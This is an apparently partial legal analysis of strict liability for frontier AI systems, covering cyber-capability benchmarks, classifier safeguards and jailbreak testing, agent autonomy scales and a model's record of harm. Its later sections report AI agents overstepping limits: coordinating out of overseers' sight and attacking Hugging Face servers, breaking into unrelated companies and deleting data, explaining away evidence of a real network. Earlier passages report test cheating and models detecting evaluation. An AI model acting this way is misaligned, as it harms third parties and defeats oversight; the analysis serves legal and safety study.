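Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In April, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" certain groups make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model reached CB-2 only if it could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In one exercise that month, teams used Mythos 5 to design a defence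 against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had.

The new definition is probably clearer than the old one. But if liability for accidents depended on CB-2, the company would have changed the threshold two months after conceding that, on one reading, its own model had crossed it. A legislature could borrow the wording of a company's threshold, but it would have to freeze the text and give someone other than the company the power to change it.

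### What the tests of Mythos found

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it by using it to make the software do something it shouldn't. These are separate skills, and Mythos's lead over other models depends on which one a test measures. The figures below are Anthropic's, for models without the safeguards it added to Fable 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
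| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a flaw without hints and crash the program (OSS-Fuzz) | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Share of the steps towards a full exploit (ExploitBench) | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Build a full working exploit for Firefox 147 | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Mythos 5 scores less than six percentage points above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already released to the public, on CyberGym, but succeeds ten times as often on the Firefox test. A legal threshold of 80% on CyberGym would only narrowly separate the two models, whereas both would score far from a threshold of 50% on the Firefox test, one above it and the other below.

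The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and similarly concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear and large improvement at developing exploits. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

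Its evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. Much of that increase may come from more searching rather than greater ability, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may lie in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

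### Safeguards on or off

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. A small group of vetted organisations got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, and the general public got Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If one flags a request as related to hacking or sensitive biology, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers it. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5's results on hacking tasks are therefore close to the Opus 4.8 column in the table, so a sorting rule has to specify which column counts.

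Animal law would count the abilities an AI system has without its safeguards, since a tiger is a dangerous animal however strong its cage. The test for abnormally dangerous activities depends on the danger that remains after reasonable care. Classifiers are a form of care, so a court applying that test would want to know how well they work.

The safeguards appear to work well but not perfectly. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In a public competition to defeat very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. Testers at the AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry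 out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

Classifiers also offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

For the developer, it seems better to classify the model with its safeguards off. Anthropic has said that it set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and hopes to narrow them, so a legal category that depended on them could change with any update. Safeguards would still reduce what a strictly liable developer pays, even though they would not change the legal category. Suppose that releasing the model without classifiers would cause $400 million of expected harm a year, and that classifiers prevent 95% of it. A developer that uses them expects to pay $20 million a year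 instead of $400 million.

The answer is different for a deployer. A company that builds a booking service on Fable 5 can't switch the classifiers off, and in practice it has a model that hacks about as well as Opus 4.8. It would be odd to make that company strictly liable for an ability it never received.

The US government treated the two versions alike. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that export controls imposed on 12 June barred foreign nationals from accessing either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the news site TestingCatalog, the order came after a way around the safeguards was discovered, although the weaknesses found were limited and other models shared them. If so, officials may have thought these safeguards too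 unreliable to count, without thinking that safeguards should never count.

### Ramakrishnan's three abilities

A legislature that classifies models with their safeguards off must still choose a level of ability. Ramakrishnan objects that his three examples differ only in degree of risk: attacking critical infrastructure without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding flaws in simple code. He grants for the sake of argument that the first, which could kill thousands of people, is abnormally dangerous. But the riskier a model is, the more caution and justification its release requires, and he thinks negligence law already provides a more open way to decide how much. On this view, a court that chooses the level of ability is making a negligence judgement without calling it one.

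He adds that strict liability is much less appealing when there is a good reason to release a dangerous model. If many attackers already have powerful hacking models, publishing the weights of another one might help defenders more than it helps attackers, and he thinks a rule that ignores this benefit will look worse as such models spread. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, suggests that many attackers may soon have such models. He reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer believe powerful hacking abilities can be kept from malicious users.

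The test results support part of his argument, because the ability to find flaws looks like a continuum that models have moved up gradually. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. Such evidence would make a line between sophisticated and simple code hard to defend.

However, his list leaves out exploitation, which comes between finding a flaw and attacking a power grid. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often got partway but rarely finished, while both Mythos models usually finished. In June 2026 a legislature could have drawn a line between Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, with little doubt about which side each was on. Later models may fill that gap, since it reflects which models existed at the time rather than a natural boundary.

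A more general reply is that the law often draws lines through continuous quantities, such as Germany's 20 km/h limit and the 51 cm height for male XL Bullies, even though a vehicle that does 21 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one that does 20. Choosing such numbers does require a judgement about risk, as Ramakrishnan argues, but the legislature makes it once, in advance and for everyone. A court then only has to check whether the number was exceeded, whereas in a negligence case it has to weigh the risk again for each defendant. For a developer planning a release, most of the value of a line is that the legislature has already made the judgement, even if a court would later have made the same one.

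This answers the conceptual objection, but capability is harder to measure than speed or height, and two teams testing the same model may get very different scores. The law can tolerate some measurement error. In England the limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 ml of breath, but police have traditionally not prosecuted below 40, to allow for inaccurate machines. A margin like this works when errors are random and small. It would not help if testers tried less hard than an attacker would, because their scores would always be too low.

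The line would also go out of date. The AI Security Institute tracks cyber ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by

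2^(24/8) = 8

while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by

2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

A legislature that based its threshold on the first estimate would have badly misjudged how soon ordinary models would cross it. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

### How far a score can be trusted

A test score applies to the version of a model that was tested, which may not be the version on sale. In the AI Security Institute's first published results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. By June, the institute was reporting that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, and that Mythos 5 had also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The results probably differ because the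 institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April, and says that some testers used the early one.

Chance also affects the results, because long tests are expensive and testers run them only a few times. Suppose the legal threshold were success in half of all attempts. A model that really succeeds half the time has a 17% chance of finishing three or fewer of ten runs, so a developer could report such a score in good faith for a model that meets the threshold.

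Running more trials adds less information when most successes depend on the same few flaws. The Firefox test has 250 trials, but almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, so the result partly measures how well the model handles those two. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview remained ahead of older models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly did better than before.

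Different tests also rank models differently. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that third-party testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. A month later, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It attributed earlier claims of parity partly to the early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On the harder ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 got 34% of the way to a full exploit on average, while Mythos Preview got 69% of the way.

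Easy tests can't separate the strongest models, and new tests do not stay hard for long. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, so the company did not run it on Mythos 5. The nonprofit evaluator METR tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. A statute that named a particular test would probably need a new test within a year or two.

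Test scores can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that one of its research tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI model, had been running on whatever type of processor was available. When it repeated the test on a single type of processor, the score for Sonnet 4.6 rose by 59%. The company had also originally published the wrong figure for that model. Developers run most of these tests themselves, and a liability rule would give them a reason not to check too closely for errors.

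Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour in use. Anthropic saw more signs of this in Mythos 5 than in earlier models. It thinks this is unlikely to have undermined its conclusions about how the model behaves, but expects the problem to grow.

The largest uncertainty is probably how hard the testers try. A model can become more capable after training if someone gives it better tools, better instructions or more time. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the institute expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it tested Opus 4.6 on making a piece of code run faster. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up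 with the standard scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up on this task with eight hours of skilled human work. If that had been a liability threshold, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether the same weights were classed as ordinary or abnormally dangerous.

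## Autonomy and access to tools

The model that deleted PocketOS's database needed a tool for running commands, a token that gave access to the company's storage, and a set-up that let it act before anyone approved. It could not have deleted anything from an ordinary chat window. People tend to use "autonomy" to cover three separate properties that each need their own measure: how long a task a model can complete alone, how much freedom its deployer gives it, and what it can reach (the internet, credentials, payments, machinery). Only the first is a property of the model itself, and the other two depend on how it is deployed.

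### How long a task a model can complete

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. It then gives the model some tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length:

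p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An 8-hour horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works unattended. Models usually finish several times faster than people do.

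In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

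The error range for a single model can be very wide. In June, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. That figure counts cheating as failure, and METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, while excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The Decoder reported that METR's tests at the time contained 228 tasks, of which only five were 16 hours or longer.

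Hours are also an uneven unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any one model's score, but a liability threshold would have to use an individual model's score.

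A horizon measured on software is also weak evidence about other work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. The November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. An agent that manages a warehouse could be far less competent than its model's software horizon suggests, which might make it more dangerous for liability purposes.

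### How much freedom the deployer allows

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper defines five levels, named after the user's role. The last column of the table below applies these levels to an agent whose next step would be to delete a database.

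| Level | User's role | How they share the work | Before the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The user has to ask for it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The user can strike the step from the shared plan |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes | The agent may raise it when it consults the user |
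| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | The agent asks, if deletions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | Nothing has to happen |

At level 4, a lot depends on which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action, and that a user who has lost interest may approve whatever appears on the screen.

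The numbering is not standard. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these five levels. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, so a statute that referred to "level 3 autonomy" would have to define the term.

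Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's autonomy level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and it is at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, they add a little more human involvement in each round until it reaches that rate. This seems a poor fit for liability, because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well. An incompetent agent that nobody supervises would get a low autonomy level because it would never reach the success rate alone, even though it is more dangerous to the people around it than a competent one.

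Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, suggest reading an agent's code instead of running it. They grade five attributes as low, middle or high: the actions the agent can take, the environment it runs in, how freely several agents can interact, when they consult a person, and how well people can observe them. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. One AutoGen setting controls when the agent seeks human input. With "always", it seeks input after every step, with "terminate" it carries on until it receives a command to stop, and with "never" it doesn't wait for anyone.

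Three researchers graded ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on, and seven never consulted the user. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement was 0.65 for the human's role but only 0.30 for the available actions, partly because people who build on AutoGen add their own tools. The low agreement on available actions is unfortunate because they probably matter most to anyone the agent might harm.

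Code inspection also leaves some hard cases unresolved. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and they think the answer may depend on what the actions are. Some applications are also hard to classify because one agent talks to a person while others do the work unsupervised.

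### What users allow in practice

Anthropic can observe some of this directly because it runs the coding agent Claude Code and sells other companies access to its models through an API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers both, using data from late 2025 and early 2026.

Claude Code usually worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. The 99.9th percentile of these turns rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were choosing to give the agent more freedom. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience.

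The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic concludes that the law should not require approval of every action. The company sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data count against a sorting rule that treats automatic approval as a sign of carelessness, because such a rule would mostly catch the people who know the tool best.

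Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by other companies' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, so 73% is an upper limit. Human involvement was lower on harder tasks, at 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

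Anthropic's follow-up study in June, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that Claude Code's users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A person described as in charge may therefore have chosen the goal but not the step that caused the damage.

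### An inventory of what the agent can reach

No standard measure of access exists, but a list would be a reasonable start. The illustrative list below separates reversible actions from irreversible ones for each kind of access.

| Access | Someone can undo | Nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Files and databases | Changing a record that has a separate backup | Erasing the only copy |
| Internet | Saving a draft | Publishing a patient's records |
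| Credentials | Changing settings with a password for one test account | Revealing trade secrets with an administrator's password |
| Payments | Placing an order that the seller will cancel | Sending cryptocurrency to a thief |
| Machinery | Turning the heating down for an hour | Releasing a toxic gas |

A deployer would fill in the list for its own system and note which irreversible actions need a person's approval. For payments, it would also need to state the spending limit, since an agent that can spend only $50 is very different from one that can empty the account.

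The list would have to include everything the agent can reach, not just what the deployer meant to give it. PocketOS would probably have left the stray token off such a list. Whether an action is reversible also depends on things outside the agent. If a command erases a volume, the data can be restored from backups held with another provider, but not from backups on that volume.

Access and freedom together determine how much damage an agent can do before somebody stops it. A rough formula, again only an illustration, is

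exposure = loss per action × number of actions before a person checks

If an agent can make 30 payments an hour of up to $200 each, and someone looks at the account every eight hours, the agent can spend up to $48,000 before anyone checks. Checking every hour reduces this exposure to $6,000, and so does lowering the payment limit to $25. A legislature could set a threshold for exposure, though the formula works much better for money than for a chemical plant, where the agent's first action may cause a catastrophe.

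### Whether autonomy is dangerous by itself

The argument that autonomy raises danger rests on lost chances to stop an error. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 1% chance of a harmful mistake, independent of the others. Over ten unsupervised steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10%, and over a hundred steps it is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a person checks each step and catches nine mistakes out of ten, the chance over a hundred steps drops to about 10%.

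Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risk grows as users give up control, and that nobody should build systems able to write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Their scale runs from systems that only display a model's output to systems that write and run new code. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the mistake was discovered only because people compared different warning systems.

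They analyzed research papers, product marketing and news coverage, so they could identify ways autonomy could do harm but not measure how often it does. They also find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Feng and colleagues can think of one, when the material is so complex that a person who intervenes makes the result worse. They would also accept full autonomy in a closed environment if the developer is careful.

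The counterargument is that autonomy does little harm without access. A thermostat works for years without anybody approving its decisions, and it is harmless because it can only switch the heating on and off. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that runs constantly in the background, unsupervised, but can use only a calculator. In Anthropic's data on real cases, Claude rated actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automated checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

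Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) build this distinction into a framework that Anthropic summarises. They describe an agent by its autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of work it can do). A thermostat would score high on autonomy and very low on everything else. A coding agent with an administrator's password scores high on efficacy even if it constantly asks for permission. The framework gives each agent a profile rather than a single score, which seems right for a sorting rule too, because averaging the four would hide dangerous combinations.

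Both arguments can be true, because autonomy multiplies the harm an agent's access makes possible. In the exposure formula, the number of unchecked actions hardly matters if each causes almost no loss. The thermostat would no longer be harmless if it controlled a refrigerator full of vaccines. Autonomy therefore looks like a good sorting property only when combined with access to irreversible actions.

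### Properties that change in minutes

Anthropic describes autonomy as something that emerges from a particular deployment, not as a fixed property of a model. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but a user can turn that off. In AutoGen, a developer can change the human input setting from "always" to "never". Giving a system a password to expand its access takes even less effort. By contrast, an elephant's keeper cannot change its species, and the German rule for slow vehicles relies on a top speed that the manufacturer builds in.

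The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues have this problem. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, for one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. Changing any of these, such as by adding a tool that can alter a database, could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker renewal for minor updates. A company that adjusts its agents every week might still be renewing certificates much of the time, and an agent could do damage after a change but before the next test.

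A court has an easier task than a certifying body, because it only has to find out how the system was set up when the harm occurred. Posner did much the same in the tank car case when he classified the shipment rather than the chemical. The court would need a record of the agent's settings and permissions, and all ten applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected kept at least some logs. If a deployer had lost or deleted the record, a statute could require the court to presume that the agent had unsupervised access to whatever it damaged.

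The deployer can also know its category in advance because it chooses the settings, but the model's developer often can't. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate requests from another company's software into a single session, and it can't always see whether a person is reviewing the agent's work.

### One model, first as a chat service and then as an agent

Suppose a company that manages blocks of flats uses a model to answer tenants' questions about their heating. If an answer is wrong, a tenant or an engineer still decides what to do. A year later, the company gives the same model credentials for the boilers' control system and lets it act without approval. One freezing night, the model mistakes a faulty sensor reading for a gas leak and shuts down the boilers, causing pipes to burst and flood forty homes.

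The weights are identical in both years, so any rule that sorts models would put the chat service and the boiler agent in the same category, while a rule that sorts deployed systems would separate them. The company is the obvious party to hold strictly liable, because it decided what to connect to the model and who would check the model's actions, and it could have kept an engineer on call to confirm each shutdown.

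Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe how such a company could already be liable under US negligence law for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. But they also give a reason to hold the AI provider responsible. Economists often want to put liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and a user may be unable to detect or correct an agent's defects. Providers object that they can't anticipate how customers will deploy their products. Gabison and Xian want the law to clarify everyone's rights and then let providers and users divide the risk by contract. That could work between the developer and the property company, but the flooded tenants did not sign the contract and need to know whom to sue.

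Strict liability for the deployer, rather than the developer, better discourages uses of agents that do more harm than good. Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, and ten of them connect the model to boilers, each causing $50,000 a year of expected harm despite reasonable care. If only the developer is strictly liable and it charges everyone the same, it raises each customer's price by $500. A property company that saves $30,000 a year by automating its boilers will still do so, although the expected harm is greater than the saving. If the company itself is strictly liable, it faces the full $50,000 and keeps its engineer instead of automating. The developer could get the same result by charging more for boiler control, but only if it can tell which customers are using the model that way.

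That reasoning changes when the developer supplies the whole agent. If it sells a product for running boilers, with the connections ready-made and approval turned off by default, it has chosen the dangerous combination itself and can set a price that reflects the risk. Both companies should then be in the strict category, and the tenants should be free to sue either. The case for including the developer is weaker if it supplied only a general-purpose model and the customer switched off the approval step.

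A developer could still be strictly liable for other reasons, such as its model's ability to attack a power grid. That would be a separate sorting rule, based on what the model can do regardless of who uses it, and it would not cover the property company merely for running a chat service. Anyone drafting a bill aimed at agents has to specify which of the two rules the bill adopts, because "high-risk AI system" could refer to systems covered by either.

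If only the deployer is strictly liable, a small property company may be unable to pay for forty flooded homes, and a company that expects to go bankrupt has less reason to keep the engineer. A legislature could require liability insurance before anyone gives an agent unsupervised control of machinery, much as Britain does for people who keep dangerous wild animals. The insurer would then have its own reasons to ask what the agent can access and who supervises it.

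## A model's record of harmful behaviour

An insurer deciding whether to cover an agent would presumably also want to know how the same model had behaved elsewhere. The known-tendency rule for animals already gives legal effect to a record of past behaviour. It applies when the tendency is abnormal for the animal's category, the keeper knows or has reason to know about it, and the harm results from it. In 2026 four AI companies admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, so a court could now apply this rule to an existing record.

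Suppose that in October 2026 a security firm uses Anthropic's Mythos 5 to test a client's network, with the client's permission. The model gets stuck, breaks into an unrelated company's system instead and deletes its records, although nobody has been careless. That company sues Anthropic and cites the earlier break-ins. It would have to prove all three conditions and persuade the court that Anthropic is the model's keeper and that lost data is physical harm.

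### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and without internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal store. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

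The agents communicated by leaving messages in the software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised this as unethical and outside their task. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

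OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, the day after it connected its agents with the break-in, but it had seen signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

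These dates could make the July attack a known-tendency case. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages at the time. That may not help OpenAI much, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. A better defence is that staff had seen agents attack only OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so more evidence of who knew what may emerge.

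### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that Anthropic identified on 24 July and disclosed on 30 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, which it disclosed in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told each model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and said that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The models had internet access by mistake. They also ran without the classifiers that Anthropic adds to its public products.

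| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It planned to plant a booby-trapped software package for the target to install | Published the package on a public registry, where 15 outside systems ran it, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognised the company as real and stopped |
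| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the secret, and a real company had nearly the same name as the target | Took user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | It lost access in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its target, and the command for giving up did not work | Took administrator control of a stranger's system and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

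In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its later assessment describes models that explained away evidence and took reckless steps to finish a task. Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions came with written reasoning that clearly accepted evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems.

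Meta and Google have published much less. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its Muse Spark model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that it made changes there. Meta confirmed this on 5 August but, according to WUWM (2026), would not say more about what the model did.

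*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about the break-ins in July but did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google would count as knowing from July, but someone harmed in August would have struggled to prove that it knew.

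### Proving that the developer knew

US courts often admit evidence of earlier accidents if the circumstances were substantially similar, and they tend to require less similarity when the evidence only has to show that the defendant had notice. In the October example, Anthropic would argue that the circumstances differed because it had told its models they were in a simulation, while the security firm was working on a real network. An incident in a different test weakens that argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet when the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. The institute reported this on 4 August.

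After that summer, the developers could hardly deny knowing about the incidents. A US senator had written to Meta's chief executive about the company's break-in (Blunt Rochester, 2026). But a developer can know about individual incidents without knowing that its model tends to behave that way. Anthropic's July report mostly shows that the company knew about the incidents, while its September assessment describes and names a pattern of behaviour. A court could still find that Anthropic had reason to know of the tendency in July, since it already had the transcripts.

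System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, can show that a developer knew of a problem earlier. Anthropic says its cards had described milder versions of both problems. Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. The price-fixing seems too different from hacking to count as notice of it, but the search for credentials is much closer. Anthropic also discloses that it trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. That version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. This disclosure would probably help a negligence claim more than a known-tendency claim, because it identifies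 a precaution that Anthropic considered and left out.

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 found a password and used it to take over a stranger's system. Anthropic did not discover the transcript until August. By then, the PocketOS agent, which ran on Opus 4.6, had misused a stray token in much the same way, about three months after the January incident. The older Restatement distinguishes "reason to know", which depends on information a person already has, from "should know", which can include a duty to investigate. A transcript that nobody has read probably doesn't give a company reason to know, so PocketOS's customers would have to argue in negligence that Anthropic should have looked.

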